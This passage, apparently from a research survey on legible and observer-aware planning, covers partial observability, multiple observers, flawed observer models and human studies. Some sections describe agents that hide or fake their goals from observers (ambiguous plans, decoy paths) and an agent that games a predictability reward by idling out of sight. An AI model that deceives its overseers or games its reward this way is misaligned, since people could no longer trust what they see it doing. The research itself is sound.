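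Recognising the leader's goal sooner helps a team only if it saves more time than the leader's detours add. On the 5×5 and 8×8 foraging grids, the time saved and the time added were roughly equal. The researchers used the same starting positions for both leaders, but their statistical test did not account for this pairing, so it may have missed a small benefit.

In pursuit, the benefit disappeared on larger grids, the opposite of the pattern in foraging. Faria and colleagues suggest that a legible leader's detours give the prey time to cluster, while an ordinary leader goes straight for them. That could explain the result on the 15×15 grid, where the follower recognised the prey sooner but the team was no faster. It explains less on the 20×20 grid, where the follower needed about 41 steps to identify each prey with either leader, so the signalling had failed. The prey's movement may be the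 problem, since a route that clearly leads to one animal can point to another a few steps later.

Faria and colleagues propose that a leader could act legibly while the prey are spread out and switch to its ordinary policy when they start to cluster. They also warn that legible behaviour may help opponents organise. The prey in their experiment only ran from the nearest danger and never tried to infer which of them the hunters were after, so the experiment didn't test legible behaviour against opponents that can make that inference.

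## Observers who see only part of the behaviour

The observers considered so far usually saw every state the agent passed through, even when they couldn't see its actions. In a warehouse or an office, shelves and walls hide the agent for part of its trip, and cameras sometimes fail to detect it. A legible agent then has to choose both where the observer will see it and what it does there.

### Plans that leave few goals possible

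Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, study this problem for plans whose actions never fail. The inputs are a description of the task, a list of possible goals that includes the true one, and an observation function, which assigns a signal to every pair of action and resulting state. Different pairs may share a signal. The observer knows these inputs but not which goal is the true one, and she receives only the signals.

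The observer's belief is a set of possible states, without probabilities. After each signal, her new set contains the states that the agent could have reached from the previous set by an action that gives this signal. A plan is j-legible if the states in her final set satisfy at most j of the possible goals. An agent that wants to hide its goal can look for a k-ambiguous plan, which leaves at least k goals possible.

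In one example, the agent manages a port. The observer knows which crates are there at the start, but her informants report only that the port loaded something onto a ship or that new cargo arrived. She can work out which crate is on the ship if the port loads a sensitive crate before taking in new cargo, but not if the new cargo arrives first. The two plans have the same cost and differ only in the order of their actions.

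The test for legibility uses only the observer's final set of states, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that she receives the signals after the agent has finished. It therefore measures whether she can infer the goal, but not how early. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) describe a robot that builds either a chair or a table while the observer sees what kind of part it is holding. They suggest that a robot building a chair should start with the seat or the back, since a table has legs too. By their definition, however, starting with the legs would be just as legible, because the observer will have seen the seat by the end either way.

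The earlier version also demonstrates an agent controlling how much a person notices. A real robot adds sugar to a cup, and the person watching thinks it might be adding salt. If the robot asks her to pass the sugar, she pays attention and sees which ingredient it picks up. If it asks her to stir, she is distracted and learns only that it picked up some ingredient. The researchers wrote these effects on her attention into the planner's model.

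To find a legible plan, the program searches over the actual state together with the observer's set. It favours steps that bring the true goal closer and keep the unwanted goals far from the states in her set. The number of possible sets is enormous. A task described by five yes-or-no facts has 32 states and about 4.3 billion sets of states. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. (The PSPACE result for OAMDPs assumed a limited number of steps, and this one doesn't.)

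The method's tests used 50 random problems from each of three standard domains. The observer saw the type of each action, such as "stack", but not which objects it involved. On average, legible plans were 15 to 29 per cent longer than optimal ones and took three to four minutes to find, compared with one to eight seconds for an optimal plan. These averages leave out 25 of the 150 problems, on which the search for a legible or an ambiguous plan exceeded its 20-minute limit.

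### Routes that come with a lookup table

A supervisor watching many robots may first look at one when it is already halfway to its destination. *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments* (Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues, 2024) designs routes that let her identify the destination quickly, whenever she starts watching. The planner takes a map of connections between places, one origin, several destinations and a list of the connections she can't see. It returns one route to each destination and a table that matches every sequence of s observations with a destination.

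A set of routes is s-legible if it meets two conditions:

- no route has s hidden connections in a row;
- no two routes to different destinations contain stretches of s moves that look the same to the observer.

The legibility delay is the smallest s that works. Suppose two routes have five corridors each and share only the third. If the supervisor sees every corridor, the delay is 2, because any two moves in a row include a corridor that belongs to only one route. If the second and fourth corridors on each route are hidden, she may see only the shared corridor during three moves in a row, so the delay is 4.

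When s is 1, the routes can't share any connection. The planner can find such routes by solving a maximum-flow problem in which each connection carries at most one unit and one unit has to reach every destination. For a larger s, it builds a new graph in which each connection represents a stretch of s moves on the map, so routes that share no connection in this graph share no such stretch on the map. If every connection also has a weight, the planner can look for the routes with the lowest total weight for a given delay, or for the shortest delay within a limit on total weight.

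The method needs a more elaborate graph when connections are hidden, because two different stretches may look identical to the observer. Bernardini and colleagues report that, with this change, the method is as effective when the observer sees only part of the behaviour as when she sees all of it.

This supervisor uses the table to look up what she saw and infers nothing from how efficient a robot is, so even a very roundabout route won't mislead her. A passer-by without the table would first have to learn the routes by watching many trips. The table works only if every robot follows its route exactly. If a robot took another robot's route by mistake, the supervisor would read off the wrong destination and have no reason to doubt it.

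### Tracking a state the observer cannot see

In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet allow for actions with random outcomes. They extend the OAMDP to a model they call the PO-OAMDP, which has three new parts:

- an observation function O(o | a, s′), the probability that the observer receives observation o when the agent takes action a and reaches state s′;
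- a target ψ = φ(s, a, s′), which is whatever the observer is trying to infer, and which each transition determines anew;
- a reward that may depend on her belief about the target before and after the transition.

"Nothing seen" can be one of the observations. The agent's goal is now part of the state, so a state might be "in cell 12, heading for A". The observer has a belief b(s) over all such combinations and updates it after each observation:

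new b(s′) ∝ Σ O(o | a, s′) P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) b(s)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. For each state the agent might have been in, the observer uses the softmax policy π to work out what it would probably do there and where that would take it. She then weights each result by how well it fits what she saw. This is filtering in a hidden Markov model. Her belief in a goal is the sum of b(s) over all positions the agent might be in with that goal.

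An observer can also learn from seeing nothing. Suppose she watches a doorway through a camera and thinks goals A and B are equally likely. She expects a robot heading for A to enter the doorway now with probability 0.9, and one heading for B with probability 0.2.

| What she receives | Belief in A, reliable camera | Belief in A, camera that misses the robot half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in the doorway | 0.82 | 0.82 |
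| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.38 |

A robot heading for B can make its goal clear by staying out of view, though this works much less well if the camera is unreliable. In one of the grids that Lepers and colleagues tested, an agent does this by avoiding the visible cell straight ahead. An agent heading for the middle goal would probably have appeared in that cell, so the observer's belief in that goal drops when she sees nothing.

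The agent is assumed to always know what the observer has seen. This is reasonable if the observation depends only on where the agent is, because the agent can then work out what the observer saw. With the unreliable camera, someone would have to tell the robot whether the camera had caught it, and a robot passing a busy person usually can't know whether she looked up. The assumption lets the agent plan over pairs of state and belief as before, instead of facing the harder I-POMDP again, and the problem stays PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps.

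### Goals that switch and steps that people can foresee

An agent's type never changes in an OAMDP, but the target in a PO-OAMDP can change at every step, so the model also covers goals that switch mid-task. People seemed to allow for such switches in Baker and colleagues' experiments. If the goal can switch, early signals become less informative while the robot is out of sight, and it may have to show itself again. For example, if the observer expects the robot to switch between two goals with probability 0.05 per step, her belief in one of them falls from 0.9 to 0.64 after ten steps in which she learns nothing. Lepers and colleagues mention using their model for changing goals, but the goals in their experiments stay fixed.

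The target can also be a fact about the agent's surroundings. In another of their examples, the observer wants to know which doors in an office are unlocked. An agent can show her that two doors are unlocked by disappearing from view and reappearing somewhere it could have reached only through both.

A changing target also gives a definition of predictability for random outcomes. Earlier definitions asked whether an observer who knows the goal can foresee the rest of the agent's path, but when actions can fail, the agent itself doesn't know the rest of its path. The observer in a PO-OAMDP predicts one step at a time instead, an approach that Lepers and others had proposed in 2024. The target is either the agent's next action or its next state. She works out how probable each value is from her belief about the current state:

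b(ψ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) b(s)

This sum runs over the transitions for which φ(s, a, s′) = ψ. She then bets on the most probable value, choosing at random if several tie. The agent's reward is minus the probability that her bet fails. It is 0 if she bets correctly, −1 if she doesn't, and −0.5 if the agent does one of two things she thought equally likely. The reward for a correct bet is the same whether she gave that value a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the agent gains nothing directly from making her more confident.

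### What the agents did in the grids

The main legibility grid was an open room with three possible goals. The observer saw the agent only while it crossed one row of cells between its starting point and the goals, and again when it reached a goal. The penalty was 0.01 for each move and 1 for hitting a wall, and the discount factor was 0.99. The predictability maze had one possible goal and consisted mostly of hidden corridors, with three visible cells. The table compares the PO-OAMDP agent with an agent that follows the best policy for the task and ignores the observer. Values closer to zero are better.

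| Aim | PO-OAMDP agent | Agent that ignores the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 |
| Legibility, another grid, observer misses half of what is visible | −3.02 | −3.26 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 |
| Predictability of the next action | −1.61 | −3.41 |
| Predictability of the next state | −2.46 | −8.40 |

We expect the PO-OAMDP agent to do better than the other agent, since only it maximises the quantity in the table, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. Its total penalty was 7 to 13 per cent lower than the other agent's for legibility, but more than 50 per cent lower for predictability.

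Lepers and colleagues also tested the softmax agent that the observer expects, and it did far worse, with −6.76 for the left goal. They set β to 100, but the penalty for each move is only 0.01, so this is about the same as a β of 1 with a penalty of 1 per move. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, and the agent is about a seventh as likely to take it as a step in the right direction. The observer therefore expects a good deal of wandering, although they say that a β of 100 makes bad actions rare.

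The legible agent heading for the left goal moves to the leftmost visible cell, steps out of sight, and comes back to that cell before leaving for the goal. It does this because the rest of its route is hidden, so any doubt the observer has when the agent disappears will lower the agent's reward at every step until it arrives. In a smaller grid, where the goal is close to the visible row, the agent doesn't go back. Judging by the task rewards, the signalling adds about two moves to a 14-move trip to the left goal and about eight to a 12-move trip to the middle one.

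In the grid with noisy observations, the agent can take a short route or a longer one with more visible cells. It takes the short one if the observer always notices it in a visible cell, and the longer one if she notices it only half the time. At that rate, crossing one visible cell would give it a 50 per cent chance of being seen, and crossing three would give it an 88 per cent chance.

An explicable agent in the same room as the legible one goes to the middle of the visible row, which suits all three goals. This quickly persuades the observer that the agent isn't moving at random, but the agent doesn't try to show her which goal it has. The predictable agent moves into view early in its maze so that she knows which route it is taking, even though this route crosses an empty room where its next moves are harder to guess.

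Some of these agents needed a task reward to finish. Without one, the agent with predictable actions settled in a hidden corner and chose "down" forever. The observer believed it was somewhere else, where going down made sense, so she predicted every action correctly and the agent lost no reward. The legible agent needed a task reward because its other reward nearly vanished once the observer was almost sure of the goal. The explicable agent needed none in these tests, because an agent that never arrives soon looks aimless.

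For problems without discounting, Lepers and colleagues prove that the agent has to finish if its reward at every step stays below some fixed negative number. Negative rewards alone aren't enough, since penalties of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 1, however long the agent delays. They address this by adding the task reward with a small weight.

The HSVI solver stopped when its upper and lower bounds at the start were within 0.001 of each other, or after an hour. To tighten the initial bounds, Lepers and colleagues noted that the agent can always follow a known policy that reaches the goal, so it never has to face the worst possible belief for longer than that trip takes. For a trip of 14 moves, this raises the lower bound for legibility from about −141 to about −19. The tighter bounds usually gave better results for a given running time, especially for legibility and explicability.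 The solver converged much faster on the predictability problems, probably because corridors offer fewer routes than an open room.

### Several observers at once

Several observers may each see a different part of an agent's behaviour, and the agent may not want all of them to know its goal. Bernardini and colleagues describe a later method by Kulkarni and colleagues for one friendly and one hostile observer. The agent follows a single plan that gives the two observers different signals, revealing its intention to the friendly observer and hiding it from the hostile one.

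*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) treats the same conflict for continuous paths whose outcomes are certain. Each observer sees one region of a flat map and has a weight between −1 and 1, positive if she is friendly and negative if she is hostile. A path's legibility to an observer is Dragan and colleagues' score, calculated only for the part she sees. The aim is to maximise the weighted sum of legibility to friendly observers and of 1 minus legibility to hostile ones.

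The program DUBIOUS starts with a straight line and improves it by trying random variations. When there are hostile observers, its path either heads for a decoy goal while they are watching or stays out of their sight. The table shows how legible the straight line and the program's path are to each observer. The path in the second row stays out of the hostile observer's sight, and the paths in the last two rows use a decoy.

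| Scene | Friendly observer, straight line | Friendly observer, DUBIOUS | Hostile observer, straight line | Hostile observer, DUBIOUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One friendly observer | 0.440 | 0.452 | – | – |
| Views overlap in part | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0.438 | 0 |
| Friendly view (weight 1) inside hostile view (−0.25) | 0.431 | 0.390 | 0.442 | 0.400 |
| Hostile view (weight −1) inside friendly view (0.25) | 0.442 | 0.369 | 0.431 | 0.368 |

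In the first scene, the path that is most legible to an observer who sees the whole map scores only 0.333 for an observer who sees part of it, less than the straight line does. The path swings away from the other goals, as usual, which takes it out of the region that the second observer can see. A planner that ignores an observer's limited view can therefore do worse than one that ignores legibility.

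The program works well when it can show the path to one observer and not the other. When one observer's view lies inside the other's, anything that misleads the hostile observer also misleads the friendly one. Yammanuru and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but the program also falls short of its own aim in the third scene, where its path scores 0.54 under their proposed weighting and the straight line scores 0.57. This is probably because the program rewards movement towards a decoy goal, which isn't quite the same as making the true goal hard to recognise. The paths also become more extreme the longer the program runs, because nothing in the score limits exaggeration.

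The hostile observer in the second scene gets a zero because Yammanuru and colleagues give anyone who sees nothing a probability of zero for the true goal, although she could still guess. They also don't let her infer anything from the agent's absence, but the observer in a PO-OAMDP would draw a conclusion from it. If she had expected an agent with some other goal to cross her region, an agent that went round it to hide its goal could end up revealing that goal.

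## When the agent's model of the observer is wrong

A legible agent plans its actions using a model of the observer. If the person watching considers different goals, starts from different beliefs or understands the world differently than the model assumes, the best plan for the modelled observer can mislead her. The agent usually won't find out, because most of these methods calculate her belief without ever checking it.

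### A goal the agent left out

In the earlier three-action example, an agent heading for A goes left to show that it isn't heading for B. Suppose the observer thinks the agent might instead be heading for C, which is further left. The Q-values for C are −4 for left, −6 for straight and −8 for right. With β = 1, she expects the agent to go left with probability 0.87 if it is heading for C, 0.26 if it is heading for A and 0.04 if it is heading for B.

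The observer initially considers the three goals equally likely, but the agent doesn't know that she is considering C. The agent faces the same choice at three junctions in a row and goes left each time.

| Detours so far | Belief in A that the agent predicts | Her actual belief in A | Her actual belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
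| 3 | 0.998 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The first detour does nearly rule out B, whose probability drops to 0.03. But a left turn is much more likely if the goal is C than if it is A, so C gains all the probability that B loses and some of A's. The agent's prediction therefore becomes both more confident and less accurate.

Even if she initially gave C a probability of only 0.05 and split the rest equally between A and B, three detours would raise her belief in C to 0.80.

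An agent that knew about C could make its goal much clearer with a single detour. Going straight at the first two junctions makes C unlikely, and going left at the third makes B unlikely, which brings the observer's belief in A to 0.81.

Designers may find it hard to guess which goals people will think of. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of people watching reinforcement learning agents, found that the agent's goals were one of four themes in how people made sense of its learning. It also cautions that people may credit an agent with goals it doesn't have.

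### Wrong starting beliefs and wrong expectations of skill

Planners often assume that the observer initially considers every goal equally likely. The PoLMDP reward in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, for instance, has its simple form only because of this uniform prior.

Suppose there are again only two goals, but the observer is 95 per cent sure the goal is B because the robot has gone there every morning this week. One detour to the left raises her belief in A from 0.05 to 0.28. An agent that predicted 0.88 would probably stop signalling after one detour, although a second would have raised her belief to 0.74 and a third to 0.96.

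The agent can outweigh this mistake fairly easily. Each detour multiplies the observer's odds of A against B by 7.4, whatever she believed before, so enough detours will overcome any prior on A except zero.

If the agent has the wrong β for the observer, it misjudges how much each action changes her belief. Suppose the agent assumes β = 1 but the observer's β is 0.25. Each detour then multiplies her odds by only 1.65, and she needs four detours to reach the belief that the agent expected after one.

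β also stands for two different things, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, make clear. It reflects how reliably the observer expects the agent to choose well, but a low value can also represent someone who can't tell apart two routes of similar cost. The first kind of observer might raise her β after watching the robot work competently for an hour. The second kind wouldn't, because the robot's competence was never what she doubted.

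### A different picture of the world

An observer may also be wrong about what the agent can do. In the four-cell grid, a robot heading for B can show this by going up first. Suppose the observer believes there is a wall between the top left cell and B. She then thinks a robot that goes up will have to come back down, wasting two successful moves whichever goal it has. Her belief in B therefore stays at 0.50, although the robot expected it to rise to 0.81.

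The robot then goes right into B, through a wall she believes is there. Her model gives this step zero probability under both goals, so she can't use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from it.

Persiani and Hellström, whose scout robot judged legibility using its commander's map, assume that every plan the agent can make has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's model. The commander wrongly believes that a wall blocks one route, so that route has no valid counterpart in her model. They suggest that when the two models differ this much, the robot may have to explain itself, in this case by telling her that there is no wall.

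### When a signal looks aimless

Even when its model of the observer has the right goals, prior and β, an agent can signal so strongly that the observer stops believing it has a goal at all. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, for example, the detour south points to A. An agent heading for A takes that step with probability 0.08 and one heading for B with probability 0.05, but an agent picking one of its nine actions at random would take it with probability 0.11. The step therefore fits an aimless agent better than an agent with either goal.

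Suppose the observer initially assigns probability 0.10 to the agent being random and 0.45 to each goal, sees every action, and applies the same three probabilities to each further step south.

| Steps south | Belief in A, no random type | Belief in A, random type included | Belief in the random type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
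| 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Without the random type, each step makes A more believable, but once that type is included, the third step already does more harm than good. This is why the agent in the maze makes a smaller detour when Miura and Zilberstein add the random type and penalise belief in it. Dragan and Srinivasa had to limit exaggeration by capping how inefficient the motion could be, but here the observer's suspicion that the agent is acting randomly limits it.

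Sreedharan and colleagues rely on the same kind of doubt. They add a hypothesis that none of the observer's ideas about the agent is right, and it gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. When the observer sees behaviour that is very unlikely under all her other models, she shifts her belief towards this hypothesis. They conclude that "inexplicable plans are also illegible". In their reading, earlier work on legibility avoided this conclusion by giving the extra hypothesis a prior of zero, and so allowed extremely roundabout routes to count as legible.

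How much exaggeration people will accept depends on that prior. Sreedharan and colleagues assume it is smaller than the others but don't measure it. If the observer in the maze initially gave the random type a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, her belief in A would keep rising until the fifth step south.

The prior may also change as people get used to the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss earlier work suggesting that odd behaviour surprises people less the second time, and think this may be partly because people have found a new explanation for it. With the extra hypothesis, the agent can model an observer who has run out of explanations, but it can't predict which one she will come up with next. If she settles on a goal like C, the agent has the same problem as before.

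### Observers who expect a signal

Most models of goal recognition assume that the agent doesn't know it is being watched, which researchers call the keyhole assumption. A legible agent does know, and chooses its actions to make its goal clear to the observer. But its plan works as intended only if the observer still interprets those actions as if the agent didn't know it was being watched.

In the four-cell grid, a robot heading for B can go up or right with equal efficiency, so an observer who makes the keyhole assumption isn't very surprised if it goes right. An observer who expects signals might reason that a robot heading for B would have gone up to make its goal clear, so this one must be heading for A.

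*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a model that makes this reasoning precise. A signalling agent gets its usual reward plus a bonus of κ times the rise in a keyhole observer's belief in the true goal. The second row of the next table shows what an observer would believe if she expected such an agent, with κ = 5, β = 1 and the bonus applied only to the first move.

| Observer | Belief in B if the robot goes up | Belief in B if the robot goes right |
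|---|---|---|
| Makes the keyhole assumption | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Expects signals | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The second observer is justified in drawing stronger conclusions if the robot is signalling. If it isn't, it will go right on half of its trips to B, and she will then be 91 per cent sure that it is going to A.

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, expecting signals from someone who sends none or failing to expect them from someone who does. In their setting a person acts and a robot tries to infer what she wants, but the mathematics is the same. They prove which mistake is worse whenever both sides share the same payoff. In the grid, this payoff can be the average logarithm of the observer's belief in the true goal, where 0 is a perfect score.

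| Robot | Observer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Expects signals | −0.20 |
| Signals | Makes the keyhole assumption | −0.38 |
| Doesn't signal | Makes the keyhole assumption | −0.60 |
| Doesn't signal | Expects signals | −0.90 |

The proof compares neighbouring rows. The observer in the first row interprets a signalling robot in the best possible way, so the observer in the second can't do better. Signalling must not hurt a keyhole observer, so the second row is at least as good as the third. The keyhole observer in the third row interprets an ordinary robot in the best possible way, so the observer in the fourth can't do better. In the grid, an observer who expects signals from a robot that doesn't send them scores below −0.69, which is what an observer who never looked at the robot would score.

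This favours legible robots, because a robot that signals to someone who doesn't expect signals makes the milder mistake. But the ranking depends on the signals being well chosen for a keyhole observer. If the robot has left out a goal, as it did with C, signalling can easily make things worse.

Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. As the theory predicts, a program that interpreted routes as teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, it did no better than a program that interpreted routes as ordinary behaviour.

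One likely reason is that people vary. The teaching model was a better fit than the ordinary model for only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the program that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways that nobody had identified.

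When an observer expects signals, each side plans for what the other expects, which leads to the higher levels of reasoning described earlier. This needn't be a problem if the two share an aim. Milli and Dragan cite a proof that one version of this recursion converges when there are finitely many options, and in theory each further level helps.

When the agent and the observer are opponents, their attempts to predict each other may never settle. In an example from Miura and Zilberstein, an agent has two possible goals, X and Y. Its real goal is X, but it heads for Y to mislead the observer. If the observer expects a trick, she concludes that the goal is X. An agent that foresees this could head openly for X, until she foresees that too. The designer has to decide how many steps of this reasoning to assume the observer follows.

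An observer who expects signals can also be more tolerant. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that if she knows the agent is trying to be clear, she may interpret an odd detour as communication, though she can still wonder whether something is wrong with the agent.

### Misleading with the same method

An agent can deliberately exploit the observer's model. Changing only the reward in an OAMDP is enough to make the agent suggest a false goal, and the decoy paths of Yammanuru and colleagues rely on the same observer model as legible paths.

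In the two-goal version of the three-action example, an agent heading for B can pretend to be heading for A by going left. The observer's belief in A then rises to 0.88, as it would if the agent were really heading for A. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the observer cannot tell the two cases apart.

A deceiver heading for B loses 3 by going left, while an agent heading for A loses only 1. If the observer suspects that one in ten agents heading for B is a deceiver that always goes left, her belief in A would rise to only 0.66. This suspicion also weakens the signals of honest agents. Legible-looking behaviour is evidence of a goal only to the extent that agents with other goals wouldn't imitate it.

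An agent that tries to behave as an observer expects can also mislead her, because if her picture of the agent is false, its behaviour confirms her mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. They suggest that the agent could consider only plans that are already optimal for it and choose the one that best fits her expectations, which they call a lie by omission. This could still leave her with a false picture that she later relies on.

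In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues warn of a related danger, that people may mistake a system that is modelling their minds for a simple tool. These people are making the keyhole assumption without knowing it, and they have no reason to be wary.

### Observers who go and look

A supervisor who isn't sure where a robot is going can walk over for a better view. Most models of legibility don't include observers who do this, but *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes one who moves to find out the agent's goal.

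Its opening example has one monitor, two possible goals and a choice of where to put the monitor. A cell that lies on the best route to both goals is a poor choice, even though the agent is almost certain to cross it. A cell that agents usually cross on the way to only one of the goals is much better, because the monitor is informative even if it does not detect the agent.

The observer doesn't know the agent's true goal, so she can't plan to maximise her belief in it, but she can maximise the expected value of that belief, which is Σ b(θ)². Suppose she thinks two goals are equally likely, and the agent crosses a certain cell with probability 0.9 if it has one goal and 0.1 if it has the other. After watching that cell, she will assign 0.9 to one goal and 0.1 to the other, so the sum will be 0.82. If she watches a cell that the agent is equally likely to cross with either goal, the sum stays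 at 0.50.

The researchers tested several observers on grids with three possible goals. The observer could see a five-by-five area of cells in front of her, unless an obstacle blocked her view. The agent followed private preferences that could make its route look inefficient. The table shows how often the observer ended up assigning the true goal a probability above 0.5, over 50 trials per column.

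| How the observer moves | Small grid, starts near | Small grid, starts far | Large grid, starts near | Large grid, starts far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Towards the agent's most likely position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead by sampled search | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The first two observers also used a weaker inference method, which doesn't treat failing to see the agent as evidence, so their movement explains only part of the difference. The researchers describe planning ahead as comparable to the simple rule in the third row, which is fair for three of these columns. But in the large grid with a distant start, planning ahead succeeded half as often. There the search looked only about four steps ahead on average, often too few to reach a point where the observer would see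 the agent.

If the observer can move to get a better view, a legible agent may not need to take a detour for her, but once she has moved, its assumptions about what she can see are out of date. The active observer in this work still makes the keyhole assumption and knows the full list of goals. The researchers leave agents that respond to her for future work. If each side planned for the other, the problem would again need something like an I-POMDP.

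### Getting a better model of the observer

One way to get a better model is to learn it from data. *SLOT-V* notes that earlier researchers wrote their observer models by hand, and proposes using supervised learning instead, which trains the model on labelled examples.

Milli and Dragan show that a learned model can predict behaviour better and still infer goals worse. Their example, retold here with routes, has nine trips. Three go to A, two by turning left and one by going straight. Six go to B, two by going straight and four by turning right. A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly says that an agent goes straight a third of the time whichever goal it has. If it assumes equal priors, it is undecided whenever an agent goes straight. A second model wrongly says that agents heading for B go straight two-thirds of the time. It predicts the trips less well, but when it sees an agent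 go straight, it gives B a probability of two-thirds. In the data, two of the three straight trips did go to B. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many for the second model, which would reverse the result.)

The second model does better because its mistake offsets an error in the prior. Both models gave the goals equal prior probability, but B was twice as common as A in the data. With the right prior, the accurate model would also have given B a probability of two-thirds. A designer who corrects one assumption about the observer can therefore make the agent's predictions worse if the others stay wrong. Fitting a model directly to the inferences it should make would avoid this, though Milli and Dragan note that doing so is harder.

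A designer can also give the imagined observer more types. Adding a random type is easy, but it wouldn't have helped the agent that overlooked C, because someone would still have had to think of C. With a prior of 0.10 on a random type, that agent would still have predicted a belief in A of 0.70 for going left and 0.48 for going straight, so it would have gone left and pointed to C.

The agent could also ask the observer where she thinks it is going. After the first junction she would have said "C", and the agent would have known that its list was incomplete. A wrong β is harder to detect this way. An observer considering only A and B would say "A" after a left turn whether her β was 0.25 or 1, so the agent would also have to ask how sure she was. But an agent that can stop to ask can usually just say where it is going, so these questions are most useful while designers are still developing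 an agent that other people will later have to understand without asking.

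## Tests with human observers and machine learners

Researchers can check an agent's observer model by showing people how the agent behaves and asking them what they infer, but few evaluations of legible decision-making do this. Most report either the score that the agent maximises or how well a program recognises the agent's goal.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | How researchers get it | Example |
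|---|---|---|
| Model score | They calculate it with the observer model that the agent plans for. | The value of a PO-OAMDP policy |
| Simulated accuracy | They have a program watch the agent and infer its goal. | How soon the follower recognised the next food item in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* |
| Human inference | They ask people what the agent is trying to do. | How many people named the right goal |

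Model scores, such as those in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, mainly show whether the planner works. Miura and Zilberstein's 2020 conclusion that maximising legibility leads to unambiguous behaviour was a finding about the observer in their model.

A perfect model's score would match what people infer, but an agent that searches for a high score from an imperfect model will tend to find behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose a planner scores 200 plans, and the plans' real legibility and the model's errors vary independently, following bell curves of equal width. About half of the winning plan's lead over the average plan will then be error. This problem occurred with Dragan and Srinivasa's moving dot, where the model overrated the most exaggerated path.

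A simulated observer's accuracy is a stricter test only if that observer infers goals differently from the model that the agent planned for. In Persiani and Hellström's coloured tunnels, the simulated observer used the agent's own Q-values, so it shared any mistakes in them.

Model scores are also a poor way to choose between methods, because each method has an advantage on its own score, as in the maze comparison of PoLMDP and the legible MDP. Human observers could have judged which of the two was clearer, but the user study of PoLMDP compared it only with ordinary optimal behaviour.

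### People guessing a robot's goal

Faria and colleagues recruited 150 people online and showed each ten videos of a robot in a maze with six possible goals. One group watched a robot that followed a PoLMDP policy, and the other watched one that followed an optimal policy. Each group's videos came from a pool of 37.

| | Legible robot | Optimal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About 85% | About 70% |
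| Average time to answer | 15.67 seconds | 18.22 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.08 | 5.78 |

People identified the optimal robot's goal correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. Legible behaviour halved their errors, from about 30 to about 15 per cent. People who watched the optimal robot felt nearly as sure of their answers as those who watched the legible one, which suggests that they often didn't notice when they had misread it.

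The times are harder to interpret because Faria and colleagues counted a wrong answer as taking the full length of the video. A group that makes more mistakes therefore gets a longer average time even if it recognises goals just as fast. Suppose every video lasted 30 seconds and every correct answer took 13.1 seconds, whichever robot people watched. The averages would then be 15.6 and 18.2 seconds, almost exactly the reported ones. If the videos were shorter, the reported averages would mean that people who answered correctly did so sooner with the legible robot. If the videos were longer, they would mean that those people answered later with the legible robot. Average times for correct answers alone would have separated speed from accuracy.

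The significance tests also overstate how certain the results are. A Mann–Whitney test compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other, and its statistic, U, counts how often the observation from one group is higher. With 150 people in two groups, there are at most 5,625 such comparisons. The reported values of U are larger than this, so the tests must have treated the roughly 1,500 answers as if each came from a different person.

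The difference in accuracy would probably hold up under a stricter test. Assuming groups of equal size, a gap of 15 percentage points would be 2.2 times its standard error even if each person got all ten answers right or all ten wrong. The small number of videos is a bigger worry, because about 20 people watched each one. If everyone who watched the same video got the same result, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors. Neither extreme is realistic, but testing a new set of mazes would be more useful than showing the same videos to another 150 people.

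The evidence for the legible MDP is more limited. In *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein report "initial empirical evidence" that people interpret legible behaviour better. This supports the same conclusion as the PoLMDP study, but a designer can't tell from it how large an improvement to expect.

### An observer model learned from people

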